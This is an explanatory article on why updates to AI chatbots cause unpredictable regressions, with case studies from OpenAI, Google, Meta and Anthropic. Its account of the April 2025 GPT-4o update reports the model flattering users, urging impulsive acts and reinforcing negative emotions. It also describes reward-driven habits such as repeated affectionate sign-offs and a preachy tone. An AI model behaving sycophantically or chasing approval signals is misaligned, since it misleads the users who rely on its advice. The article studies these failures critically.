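# Measuring general-purpose AI models across tasks, and why small changes shift their behaviour unpredictably

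## What changes in an update, and what counts as getting worse

People use a single general-purpose AI model for thousands of tasks, from drafting letters to writing software, and its developer changes it several times a year. In April 2025 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released an update to its GPT-4o model that had done well in the company's tests and pleased the small group of users who tried it first. Three days after completing the release, OpenAI began to withdraw the update because it flattered users and fed their doubts and anger, as the company explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

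Engineers call it a regression when a system does something less well after an update than it did before. Regressions are an old problem in ordinary software. A programmer who repairs one function can break another, but can usually trace the break to particular lines of code. A language model has no clearly separate part for each task, so a developer who changes it for one purpose can unintentionally affect other tasks.

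### How a language model produces text

A chatbot runs on a language model, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of learned numbers called weights. Given some text, the model computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The surrounding software picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again, until the answer is complete. In *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, explained that the software picks at random according to the probabilities, but only from the most likely tokens, whose probabilities add up to at least a set threshold, typically 0.99 or 0.999.

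A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the most likely token. At temperature T, the software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. If three candidate tokens have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 at temperature 1, they become about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02 at temperature 0.5, and about 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19 at temperature 2. At temperature 0, by convention, the software always takes the most likely token instead of drawing at random.

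Each chosen token becomes part of the input for all later tokens, so one different choice can change the rest of the answer. At temperature 0, a tiny shift in the probabilities can change the choice only when the top two candidates are almost equally likely.

### The layers of a deployed system

The most obvious part of a model to update is its weights. Developers first train a model on bulk text and then shape how it answers, a stage called post-training. OpenAI says that it begins this stage by training the model to imitate good responses written by people or other models. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses to a prompt, a set of reward signals scores them, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. The signals cover things like whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it, and how much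 each signal counts affects the result. In the year after GPT-4o's launch, OpenAI made five major updates of this kind. For each, engineers often tested many small adjustments separately and then combined them into one model, so a fault caused only by the combination might not appear until the final round of tests.

Everything else in a deployed system can change while the weights stay the same. The system prompt contains the developer's standing instructions, placed before the user's message. Reasoning effort sets how much intermediate work the model writes out before it answers. Higher effort gives better answers but takes longer. The harness is the software around the model that manages its tools, its settings and its context, which is the text the model can see at any moment. In March and April 2026, Anthropic changed all three in Claude Code, its programming assistant. It lowered the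 default effort, shipped a harness change with a bug that discarded the model's earlier reasoning, and added an instruction to the system prompt to write less. Users complained that Claude had got worse, and Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to these changes. The weights had not changed, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026).

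The layer below the harness is the serving software, which distributes requests among machines, does the arithmetic and picks the tokens, and the layer below that is the hardware. Anthropic runs Claude on three kinds of chip (Amazon's Trainium, Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs), each of which needs its own optimisations. Defaults in the serving software can change too. In 2025 Anthropic lowered the default token-picking threshold for all its models from 0.999 to 0.99, and recorded the change in one entry of its *Release Notes*. According to OpenRouter, a service through which programmers reach many companies' models, Claude Sonnet 5 no longer supports a temperature setting. A request that includes one still succeeds but the setting has no effect, so a programmer who relied on temperature 0 gets no error message.

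A model's name therefore does not fully identify the system someone is using. None of the three problems in the Claude Code episode affected programmers who called the same models directly through Anthropic's programming interface.

### What the tests measure

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for marking the answers, and its usual result is the percentage correct. People use it to compare versions of a model, and models from different companies, on the same material. For an agent (a model that acts through tools over many steps), the score also depends on the harness and the marking. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, which tests whether an agent can reproduce published research results. One marker rejected "96.12" because the expected answer was "96.124991…", and some task descriptions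 were ambiguous. After staff fixed such faults and ran the same model in a less restrictive harness, it scored 95%.

An offline evaluation is any test that a developer runs before release, without real users, on prepared questions from public benchmarks or private collections. Anthropic divides these tests into capability evaluations and regression evaluations. Capability evaluations consist of tasks that the system mostly fails, which leaves room to measure progress. Regression evaluations consist of tasks that it already completes nearly every time, so a fall in the pass rate is a sign that something has broken. Neither type covers a failure that nobody thought to test for, and a good result can create false confidence if the questions differ from what users ask.

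In an A/B test, some users get the new version while others keep the old one, and the developer compares their reactions. OpenAI looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between two answers side by side, and patterns of use. The test measures real people doing real work, which prepared questions can't do. But a thumbs-up shows only that the user liked the answer, which may still be wrong. The test also takes days or weeks to gather enough data, and reveals little about why a number changed.

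*Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from the US standards agency NIST, describes consistent practices for valid and reproducible evaluation as "only beginning to emerge". NIST accepted comments on a draft guide to benchmark testing until the end of March 2026.

### Capability and behaviour

A model's capability is what it can do when someone prompts it well, and its behaviour is what it does by default. An update can change the behaviour without changing the capability. This distinction became prominent in 2023 in a dispute over whether GPT-4 had deteriorated. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June versions of the model and found, among other things, that the June version less often produced code that ran as delivered. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected in *Is GPT-4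 getting worse over time?*, published in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. They pointed out that the June version had started to put extra text around its code, and that the study checked only whether the whole output would run, not whether the code was correct. On their reading, the study showed a change in behaviour but not a loss of capability.

They thought the change could still do harm. People spend a good deal of effort finding prompts that work, and when those prompts stop working, it helps little to know that others would bring the ability back. For a company whose software feeds the model's output straight into another program, a few added words can be as damaging as a wrong answer.

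OpenAI's reward signals now include correctness, so post-training affects ability as well as manner. This weakens part of Narayanan and Kapoor's 2023 argument. They expected capability to stay much the same from version to version because models acquired it in the expensive first stage of training, which developers do not repeat, while later training mostly drew abilities out or suppressed them. Reasoning effort also affects how well a model solves a problem, even when its weights are fixed.

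Testers can try to distinguish a loss of capability from a change of behaviour by giving the new version a range of prompts. If one of them restores the old performance, the capability has survived. If none does, the capability may be gone, or the testers may not have found the right prompt. A loss of capability is therefore much harder to establish than a change of behaviour.

### Worse on a question, on a task, or for users

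The smallest regression is a single question that the old version answered correctly and the new version answers wrongly, which researchers call a negative flip. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) gives an example from Qwen, Alibaba's family of models. When asked which animal on Earth is the loudest, Qwen2.5 gave the expected answer, the blue whale. Its successor Qwen3, which is better on average, answered the howler monkey.

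A model's score can rise even when an update causes negative flips. Suppose the old version gets 700 of 1,000 questions right and the new version gets 750. The new version may have gained 50 correct answers and lost none, or gained 150 and lost 100. In the second case, it lost one in seven of the old correct answers, and the churn, the share of questions whose result changed in either direction, is 25%.

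Some flips between passing and failing happen by chance. An agent that succeeds at a task 75% of the time will pass one attempt and fail the next about 19% of the time (0.75 × 0.25) even without an update, which is why evaluators repeat their trials.

A regression on a whole task is a fall in the average score over many questions of one kind, such as repairing software or translating legal documents. Chance flips in opposite directions partly cancel out over many questions, so such a fall is stronger evidence than any single flip. An overall score may still not show the fall if another task improves by as much.

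Users' experience can get worse even when every task score stays the same, for instance because answers become slower or change format without notice. Whether the change counts as "worse" depends on who is judging. When Anthropic lowered the default effort in Claude Code, its own tests had shown slightly poorer results and much shorter waits on most tasks. The company considered the trade-off worthwhile, but reversed the change a month later because users said they preferred the better results. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says that one default cannot suit 500 million weekly users. James Zou, a co-author of the 2023 study, told Scientific American in *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* that it is very difficult to say in general whether a general-purpose model is improving or declining.

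### Three senses of "unpredictable"

The claim that updates have unpredictable effects can mean three things, and the evidence for each is different.

A change is *unforeseen* when the developer's tests gave no warning of it. In August and September 2025, for example, faults in Anthropic's serving software made Claude's answers worse. The company's evaluations did not detect the problems users were reporting, which Anthropic attributes partly to Claude often recovering well from isolated mistakes. Whether a change is unforeseen depends on which tests the developer ran, so better tests might catch a change that others miss.

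A change is *unforecastable* when no available signal predicts which answers will flip. Sheng and Lu searched for such signals in six updates of small open models, whose weights anyone can download, using multiple-choice, mathematics and programming questions. They tested measures of a model's confidence in its answer and measures of how far the new version had moved from the old one. Several helped in some cases, but none was best in all of them. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark, the new version's confidence worked fairly well in the five updates between closely comparable models. Given one question that had flipped and one that had stayed correct, it ranked the flipped one as riskier 82 to 85% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This test requires knowing which questions the old version got right, which is usually unknown once a model is in use. Without that knowledge,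 the figure dropped to between 59 and 63%. The old version's confidence, which a developer could measure before the update exists, predicted flips moderately well on MMLU-Pro but was close to guessing on HumanEval, a small set of programming problems. These results show only that flips are hard to forecast, and harder for some tasks than others.

An answer is *unrepeatable* when the same request gives different results from one run to the next. Random drawing makes this normal at ordinary temperatures, but answers can also vary at temperature 0. For *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, engineers at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab sent a large Qwen model the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8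 gave it as "New York City".

The cause was the load on the server. A server processes requests in batches whose size varies with load, and the batch size can change the order in which the chip adds numbers. Computers round as they add, so a different order can give a slightly different sum. When two tokens are almost equally likely, that difference determines which one the model produces. When the engineers fixed the order of the additions, all 1,000 answers were identical. The fix also made the model slower. In a separate trial with a smaller model, a job that normally took 26 seconds took 42.

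A behaviour can fit one of these senses without fitting another. The Feynman answers were unrepeatable, but the engineers could fully explain the variation and remove it. A model may flatter its users in every conversation even though its developer didn't expect it to.

No single kind of evidence covers all of this. Developers can name the cause of a bad update, which outsiders seldom see, but they choose which failures to publish. Outside monitoring and users' complaints pick up unannounced changes, usually without revealing the cause. Benchmark statistics are needed to tell how large a drop must be before a test can distinguish it from chance. Comparing two versions question by question reveals losses that a rising average hides, and the theory of scoring explains why a single number is a poor measure of a system with uneven abilities. To show that a small change caused an effect in a seemingly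 unrelated area, researchers have to alter one thing and hold the rest fixed. They mostly do this on open models, because they cannot retrain the commercial ones, and a result from a small open model may not hold for a product used by millions.

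## Training updates that made chatbots worse

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested separately. Some were meant to make better use of user feedback, the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations and more recent data. OpenAI believes the combination may have made the model more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to flatter or agree with users at the expense of accuracy or the users' own interests. The updated model urged people to act on impulse and reinforced their negative emotions. OpenAI had not fully recognised how many people were by then asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice.

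The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. OpenAI expected users to find the difference subtle, so it made no announcement. By Sunday, after two days of watching early use and reading feedback, staff knew something was wrong. They changed the system prompt that night as a stopgap, and on Monday they began restoring the previous version. The rollback took about 24 hours because they wanted to avoid causing new faults.

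### How a new reward can weaken an old one

One of the changes added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. These ratings are often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but people also tend to like answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In its first statement, OpenAI said it had relied too much on short-term feedback and had not allowed for how people's use of ChatGPT develops over time. Memory may also have contributed. OpenAI had seen it worsen sycophancy in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so in general.

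A new signal can weaken an old one even if nobody alters the old one, because training responds to the total score. The following example is an illustration with invented scores, not OpenAI's actual reward. A user plans to put all her savings into a friend's restaurant and asks what the chatbot thinks. A frank answer explains the risks, while a flattering one calls the plan brave and mentions the risks in passing. Training scores both answers for usefulness, with a weight of 0.7, and for safety, with a weight of 0.3. The frank answer gets 0.8 for usefulness and 0.9 for safety, and the flattering one gets 0.7 and 0.8:

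- Frank: 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.83
- Flattering: 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.73

The developer now adds a third signal, a prediction of whether the user will click thumbs-up. The frank answer scores 0.4 on this signal and the flattering one scores 0.9. If the new signal has weight *w*, the totals become 0.83 + 0.4*w* and 0.73 + 0.9*w*, so the flattering answer has the higher total when *w* exceeds 0.2.

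| Weight of the new signal | Frank answer | Flattering answer | Share of flattering answers after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.83 | 0.73 | under 1% |
| 0.1 | 0.87 | 0.82 | 8% |
| 0.2 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 50% |
| 0.3 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 92% |

The last column assumes that developers penalise the model during training for moving far from its starting point, as they commonly do. With the usual form of that penalty, ideal training multiplies the starting odds of the flattering answer by e^(*d*/β), where *d* is the flattering answer's total score minus the frank answer's and β is the strength of the penalty. The column uses a β of 0.02 and a model that starts out equally likely to give either answer. Under these assumptions, a modest change in one weight turns a model that is nearly always frank into one that nearly always flatters.

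Adding the thumbs-up signal at a weight of 0.3 reduces usefulness from 70% of the total weight to 54% (0.7 out of 1.3). The same arithmetic shows how two changes that are harmless separately can do harm together. Suppose the developer instead adds two new signals, each with a weight of 0.15, that score the answers as the thumbs-up signal does. Either signal alone leaves the frank answer ahead, by 0.89 to 0.865, but with both, the flattering answer scores higher, by 1.00 to 0.95.

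The weights of 0.7 and 0.3 come from a real experiment at Meta. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes it. Users of Meta's chatbot can attach a heart to an answer, though only about 0.1% of its messages get one. The team trained a small model to predict which answers would get a heart and used its predictions as a third reward, alongside helpfulness and safety. They then trained three versions of a Llama model that differed only in the weight of this reward (0, 0.1 or 0.3) and tested them on randomly assigned users, with at least a million prompts for each version.

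Compared with the version trained without the heart reward, the 0.1 version earned 9.7% more hearts and the 0.3 version 28% more. The most visible difference was a more positive, bubbly tone. Helpfulness scores fell as the weight rose, and safety scores fell by similar amounts in both versions. With too much weight on hearts, a model could learn to repeat closing lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!", probably because users often give a heart as they end a conversation. The heart predictor sometimes gave lower scores to justified refusals, since people seldom react warmly to a refusal.

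According to the paper's introduction, the method produced up to 28% more hearts "while maintaining helpfulness and safety", but the version with the 28% increase scored lower on both. Because only one weight differed, the experiment is much stronger evidence that the reward changed the model's behaviour than OpenAI's account of GPT-4o. However, it involved a different company and used hearts instead of thumbs, and other reward models, not people, scored the answers for helpfulness and safety.

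### The tests before the launch

OpenAI ran offline evaluations of the April update on mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness. The results were generally good, including those on behaviour. None of the evaluations used in the launch decision specifically measured sycophancy, even though OpenAI's Model Spec, its published statement of how its models should behave, explicitly discourages it. Some OpenAI researchers were studying related problems, such as users' emotional reliance on the chatbot, but that work was not yet part of the launch process.

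OpenAI's safety evaluations that could block a launch mostly dealt with malicious users, such as someone asking for help with a crime. A sycophantic model can harm a well-meaning user by agreeing with a bad idea. OpenAI also tested how its models answer questions about high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health. It was extending its tests of hallucination (inventing facts) and deception, but had used them more to track progress than to block releases.

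The A/B test had a different weakness. The small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it, but the company had trained the model partly on thumbs ratings and then tested it partly with the same kind of rating. If people reward flattery with a thumbs-up, a flattering model will do well in both training and testing. Similarly, in Meta's experiment, the version with the lowest helpfulness score of the three received the most hearts.

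OpenAI also asks experienced staff to talk to each new model before launch. Some said this one "felt" slightly off. The company had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time but had not told the testers to look for it. Some testers were more concerned about a change in tone and style. Managers launched the model anyway because its numbers were good and the objection was vague. OpenAI later called that the wrong decision.

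The Decoder, drawing on a New York Times investigation, gives a less flattering account of the same decision. In this account, the candidate update, called "HH" internally, won the A/B tests because users came back more often. The team responsible for the model's tone explicitly warned that HH was too sycophantic, but management approved it for the sake of engagement. If this is right, some people at the company foresaw the failure, and OpenAI's published account understates how clear the warning was. In both accounts, people who talked to the model noticed a fault that the measurements did not detect.

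### After the rollback

Restoring the March 2025 version did not entirely remove the problem because, according to The Decoder, that version also had problems with sycophancy. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, report that OpenAI's leaders were already receiving puzzling emails that March from people who described incredible conversations with ChatGPT. The April update therefore worsened an existing tendency.

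OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and to let problems with personality, reliability, hallucination or deception block a launch, even if the A/B results looked good and the only evidence of a problem was testers' impressions. It planned to give some volunteers early access, announce even subtle updates and publish their known limitations. Experts who spoke to Fortune (2025) doubted there was an easy fix and thought a full solution would need more substantial changes to how companies develop and train models.

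In August, OpenAI followed with a training change for GPT-5. It scored answers to realistic conversations for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal, according to its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025). On a fixed set of test messages, the standard GPT-5 model scored 0.052 for sycophancy, compared with 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o. In early A/B tests, sycophantic answers were 69% less common among free users and 75% among paying users. These are large improvements, but OpenAI made all the measurements itself and described the A/B figures as preliminary.

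The same model broke OpenAI's rules on threatening hate speech and on sexually exploitative content more often than GPT-4o did. Both differences were statistically significant, meaning they were unlikely to be due to chance. OpenAI's reviewers judged the sexual content to be of low severity. The model also did worse on tests of whether it puts the developer's instructions above a user's. OpenAI did not link any of this to the training against sycophancy, and the two models differ in too many ways for an outsider to tell whether that training was the cause.

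In early 2026 users complained about a different problem, ChatGPT's preachy tone. It was telling people to "take a breath" when they only wanted information, and some cancelled their subscriptions, according to Entrepreneur's *ChatGPT's New Update Will 'Reduce the Cringe' Factor*. OpenAI toned this down in March with GPT-5.3 Instant. It is unclear whether the company's earlier efforts against flattery had contributed to the problem.

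### Writing in GPT-5.2

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, acknowledged another regression at a meeting with software developers in January 2026. When asked about complaints that GPT-5.2's writing was unwieldy and hard to read compared with that of GPT-4.5, a model from February 2025, he replied, "I think we just screwed that up," as Search Engine Journal's *Sam Altman Says OpenAI "Screwed Up" GPT-5.2 Writing Quality* reports. He said the company had deliberately put most of its effort into reasoning, coding and engineering, and that it had "limited bandwidth" and sometimes neglected one thing while focusing on another.

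OpenAI's launch announcements fit his explanation. The company presented GPT-4.5 as more natural to talk to and useful for improving writing. For GPT-5.2, it emphasised spreadsheets, presentations, coding and tool use, and said little about writing beyond an improvement in technical writing for one version.

Altman described a shortage of staff time and attention, not a conflict inside the model. If OpenAI worked too little on prose, more work should fix it without making the model worse at coding, but if training for code itself damages prose, fixing the prose will make the coding somewhat worse. According to TechRadar's *Sam Altman admits OpenAI 'screwed up' the writing quality on ChatGPT 5.2*, his explanation suggests that OpenAI will always have to sacrifice some parts of ChatGPT to improve others. Altman was more optimistic. He hoped that later GPT-5 models would write much better than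 GPT-4.5, and thought that even models meant for coding should write well. His remarks show that OpenAI accepted the complaint and knew which work it had put first, but he gave no measurements of how much worse the writing was.

### A reward that spread goblins

A reward can also affect conversations in which training never applied it. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces one such case to a personality setting. From GPT-5.1 onwards, the company's models increasingly put goblins, gremlins and other creatures into their metaphors. OpenAI reports that after GPT-5.1's launch in November 2025, the word "goblin" appeared in ChatGPT's answers 175% more often than before, and "gremlin" 52% more often. Users had complained that the model was overfamiliar, and a safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins asked the investigators to include them. The company did not find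 the increase alarming at the time.

The habit grew stronger with GPT-5.4, and this time staff found a clue in the personalities that users could choose for ChatGPT. One of them, "Nerdy", accounted for 2.5% of all answers but 66.7% of all mentions of goblins. Per answer, goblins were about 78 times as common with Nerdy as without it. Its system prompt told the model to be playful and to enjoy the strangeness of the world, which explained part of the difference.

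The rest apparently came from training. OpenAI compared how each reward signal had scored answers to the same task with and without "goblin" or "gremlin". The signal meant to encourage the Nerdy personality gave higher scores to the answers with these words in 76.2% of the datasets. The developers had rewarded a playful style and had not intended to favour creature metaphors.

Training applied this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, yet mentions of goblins also became more common without the prompt, and by nearly the same proportion. OpenAI attributes this to a feedback loop in which reinforcement learning made creature words more frequent, some of the model's answers became examples for later training, and the next model learned the pattern from them. A search of the examples used to train GPT-5.5 found many mentions of goblins and gremlins, as well as raccoons, trolls, ogres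 and pigeons, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had already started training by then. It never had the Nerdy setting, but it mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 did. OpenAI added an instruction to Codex, its programming assistant, to suppress these mentions.

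The mentions of goblins did little harm, and OpenAI admits that some people enjoyed them. The case matters because no test score fell and no training measurement jumped. Employees and users noticed the habit by reading answers, and it was easy to count only because the words were so unusual. An unintended habit such as sounding too certain would be much harder to find with a word search. Controlled experiments on other models have tested more directly how training on a narrow task affects behaviour elsewhere.

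### The Gemini 2.5 Pro update of May 2025

On 6 May 2025, Google replaced the March version of its Gemini 2.5 Pro model with a new one that was better at coding. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) shows that the new version improved on two of eleven benchmarks and did slightly worse on the other nine.

| Benchmark | What it tests | March version | May version |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench v5 | writing code | 70.4% | 75.6% |
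| Aider Polyglot (whole files) | editing code | 74.0% | 76.5% |
| SWE-bench Verified | repairing real software | 63.8% | 63.2% |
| AIME 2025 | competition mathematics | 86.7% | 83.0% |
| GPQA Diamond | advanced science | 84.0% | 83.0% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | expert questions in many subjects | 18.8% | 17.8% |
| SimpleQA | short factual questions | 52.9% | 50.8% |
| MMMU | reasoning about images | 81.7% | 79.6% |
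| Vibe-Eval | understanding images | 69.4% | 65.6% |
| MRCR (128,000 tokens) | finding material in long texts | 94.5% | 93.0% |
| Global MMLU (Lite) | knowledge in many languages | 89.8% | 88.6% |

Google described this as similar performance across a range of abilities and a significant improvement in code. That is defensible, because most of the falls are small and the card gives no margins of error. AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so a fall of 3.7 points is about one problem per attempt. However, Google averaged repeated runs on the smaller benchmarks, and nine falls out of eleven are harder to attribute to chance than any single fall. The new version also followed instructions better in Google's safety tests, so it did not get worse at everything outside coding.

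Programmers had little choice about switching versions. Kilpatrick (2025) announced in *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview* that Google would now send requests for the March version to the May version, so "no action is required to use the improved model". Someone who had picked the March version for its skill with images therefore got a model that scored lower on them, without changing any code. The announcement described the gains in coding, but only the model card reported the lower scores. A month later, Google released another version and said that it had responded to feedback on the previous release by improving the style and structure of answers.

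### How often updates fail, and why

A developer's admission that a bad update passed the tests it had at the time is good evidence, because the company knows what the tests were and has little reason to invent a failure. Such admissions are much weaker evidence of how common these failures are. OpenAI explained the GPT-4o update after a public outcry, and chose to write about goblins partly because they were funny. It withdrew one of GPT-4o's five major updates, but counting withdrawals misses some failures, because the March version also had faults and was not withdrawn for them. A company that tests little or publishes little will also appear to have few failures.

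The causes of these failures are less certain than the failures themselves. A week after the launch, OpenAI called its explanation of the sycophancy an "early assessment". Going back to the previous version undid every change at once, so engineers could not tell from the recovery which change was responsible. To find out, they would have to retrain the model with one change left out at a time and measure sycophancy in each retrained model, a procedure called ablation. If only a combination of changes caused the fault, they would have to test combinations too. OpenAI's report does not describe any such experiment.

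The goblin investigation came closer, because it compared scores for the same task and tracked the habit through training. But OpenAI did not report training a second model without the Nerdy reward to see whether the habit still appeared. GPT-5.5 could have served as a rough check, but its training started before anyone knew the cause.

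## Failures caused by prompts, settings and serving software

A chatbot can get worse even though nobody has retrained the model. Anthropic has published two detailed accounts of how this happened to Claude. The first, from September 2025, concerns the software that serves the model, and the second, from 23 April 2026, concerns Claude Code. In both cases, users complained for weeks before engineers had found and fixed all the causes. xAI's chatbot Grok failed much more quickly and obviously in July 2025. According to xAI, the failure began when an update added old instructions to Grok's prompt.

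### Wrong servers and stray characters

The first of the 2025 faults began on 5 August. Anthropic was preparing to let its Sonnet 4 model accept up to a million tokens of text at once, and had set up separate servers for this. A routing error sent some ordinary requests to these servers, which gave worse answers to them for reasons Anthropic does not explain. The error initially affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, a routine change to load balancing, which spreads requests among servers, unintentionally increased this share. In the worst hour, on 31 August, it reached 16%.

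About 30% of Claude Code users during this period had at least one message misrouted. Even a low error rate can affect that many people, because each of them sends many requests. If every request had an independent 0.8% chance of being misrouted, someone who sent 45 requests would have about a 30% chance of at least one error. In reality the errors came in runs, because the routing was "sticky" and follow-up messages usually went to the same wrong server. One user could get a series of poor answers while another user of the same model noticed nothing.

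The share of requests misrouted also depended on where a customer bought access. It peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 traffic on Amazon's Bedrock service and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's Vertex AI.

The second fault began on 25 August with a configuration error on the servers that use Google's TPU chips. A speed optimisation occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context. Someone who asked a question in English might find a Thai greeting in the middle of the answer, and code could contain obvious syntax errors. The problem affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 for three days and Sonnet 4 until 2 September, when engineers reversed the change. It did not affect customers who used Claude through Amazon or Google.

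### How a repair exposed a compiler bug

The third fault came from an attempt to fix an older one. Before picking a token, the serving software has to find the most likely candidates. This is complicated on TPUs because Claude is too large for one chip, so the probabilities are spread across many. The software also mixed two levels of precision. The model computes its probabilities in a 16-bit format, which keeps only two or three significant digits, but the relevant part of the TPU works natively with 32-bit numbers. The compiler, which translates code into instructions for the chip, could therefore switch some steps to 32 bits to save time.

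As a result, steps that should have agreed on the most likely token sometimes disagreed. For example, using invented numbers, one step might work in 32 bits and record the highest probability as 0.4013. The next step keeps only tokens with at least that probability, but it works in 16 bits, where the same token's probability rounds to 0.4004. Because this is below the threshold, the software discards the most likely token.

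Anthropic first noticed such losses in December 2024, in answers produced at temperature 0, and its engineers added a workaround for that case. In August 2025, after tracing the losses to the mismatch in precision, they rewrote the token-picking code and removed the workaround, which they thought was no longer needed. The company's report gives both 25 and 26 August as the date of the change.

The workaround had been hiding another bug. To find the likely tokens quickly, the software used an approximate method that can make mistakes among the least likely candidates, where they should not affect quality. But for certain batch sizes and model configurations, the compiled code returned completely wrong results and could drop the most likely token. Suppose three candidates have probabilities of 0.90, 0.06 and 0.04. If the first is dropped, the software rescales the other two to 0.60 and 0.40.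 It can no longer produce the token the model would have chosen nine times out of ten, and the rest of the answer has to continue from a less likely one.

This bug was hard to reproduce because it depended on which operations ran before and after it, and on whether debugging tools were on. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time. Anthropic confirmed that the bug affected Haiku 3.5, a smaller model, and reversed the change there on 4 September. It did the same for Opus 3 on 12 September because complaints about that model were consistent with the bug. Engineers could not reproduce the bug on Sonnet 4 but went back to the old code there as a precaution.

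Anthropic then replaced the approximate method with an exact one, which had become fast enough to use. This correction can change answers slightly, because a token close to the probability threshold may now fall on the other side of it. Anthropic warned that in rare cases users might benefit from adjusting the threshold.

### Three changes to Claude Code

The faults of spring 2026 were in Claude Code itself, and the servers behind it worked normally. On 4 March Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium, because at high effort Opus 4.6 sometimes thought for so long that the program appeared to have frozen. A message in the program explained the change. When users complained that Claude Code seemed less intelligent, the company added a notice at startup and a more visible effort control, but most people kept the medium setting, even though they could have switched back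 with one command. Anthropic restored high effort as the default on 7 April.

The second change, on 26 March, concerned the model's memory of its own reasoning. Claude Code normally sends this reasoning back to the model at every turn, with the rest of the conversation, so the model can take into account why it made each edit. To reduce the processing this requires, the servers keep recently processed text in a temporary store called a cache. They clear it after a period of inactivity, so the first message after a long break uses more of the user's allowance. InfoQ cites an extreme case from Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, in which someone returns to a conversation of 900,000 tokens and uses up a significant part of their allowance with one message.

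Anthropic wanted to reduce this cost by deleting old reasoning once, when a user came back after more than an hour. Because of a bug, the program deleted it at every turn for the rest of the session and kept only the most recent block. If the user sent a message while the model was using a tool, the program deleted even the reasoning from the current turn. The model kept working with less and less record of why it had chosen its approach. Users noticed that it forgot things, repeated itself and chose odd tools.

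The repeated deletions also prevented the servers from reusing the cached text. Anthropic believes this is why some people reached their usage limits sooner than expected, even though the change that caused the deletions was meant to save users money. The company fixed the bug on 10 April.

The third change was a sentence in the system prompt that limited Opus 4.7 to 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in a final answer, unless the task needed more detail. Anthropic added it because the model tended to write at length, and longer answers cost more. Anthropic found no regression in several weeks of testing, so it released the instruction with the model on 16 April.

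During the investigation, engineers removed lines from the prompt to measure the effect of each, and ran a broader set of evaluations than before. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the limit on 20 April. Anthropic concluded that the limit, in combination with other changes to the prompt, had damaged coding, but did not explain how. The short passages the model writes between tool calls may help it plan.

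InfoQ describes the result as a 3% drop in quality, a broader claim than Anthropic made. The company did not name the evaluation, give a margin of error or publish the other results. When testers run many evaluations, the score on one may fall by a few per cent by chance. The drop is more convincing because it appeared in two models, but it does not show how much worse Claude Code became for the average user.

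### Why the faults took so long to find

Anthropic's engineers were looking at several faults at once, and each had its own dates and symptoms.

| Fault | Dates | Models affected | What users could notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | 5 August to mid-September 2025 | Sonnet 4 | poor answers, often several in a row |
| Corrupted output | 25 August to 2 September 2025 | Opus 4, Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4 | foreign characters, syntax errors |
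| Compiler bug | late August to 12 September 2025 | Haiku 3.5, probably Opus 3, possibly Sonnet 4 | unlikely words, inconsistent answers |
| Lower default effort | 4 March to 7 April 2026 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | less intelligent answers |
| Deleted reasoning | 26 March to 10 April 2026 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | forgetfulness, repetition, odd use of tools |
| Length limit | 16 to 20 April 2026 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 | worse code |

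A Sonnet 4 user at the end of August 2025 could run into two of these faults, and perhaps a third, while someone else had no trouble. In April 2026 Claude Code could improve for six days and then get worse again for an unrelated reason. In both years the early complaints were hard to distinguish from the usual variation in feedback. Anthropic opened its 2025 investigation only in late August, when complaints had become more frequent and persistent. Complaints rose sharply on 29 August, but engineers did not immediately connect the rise with that day's load-balancing change because such changes were routine.

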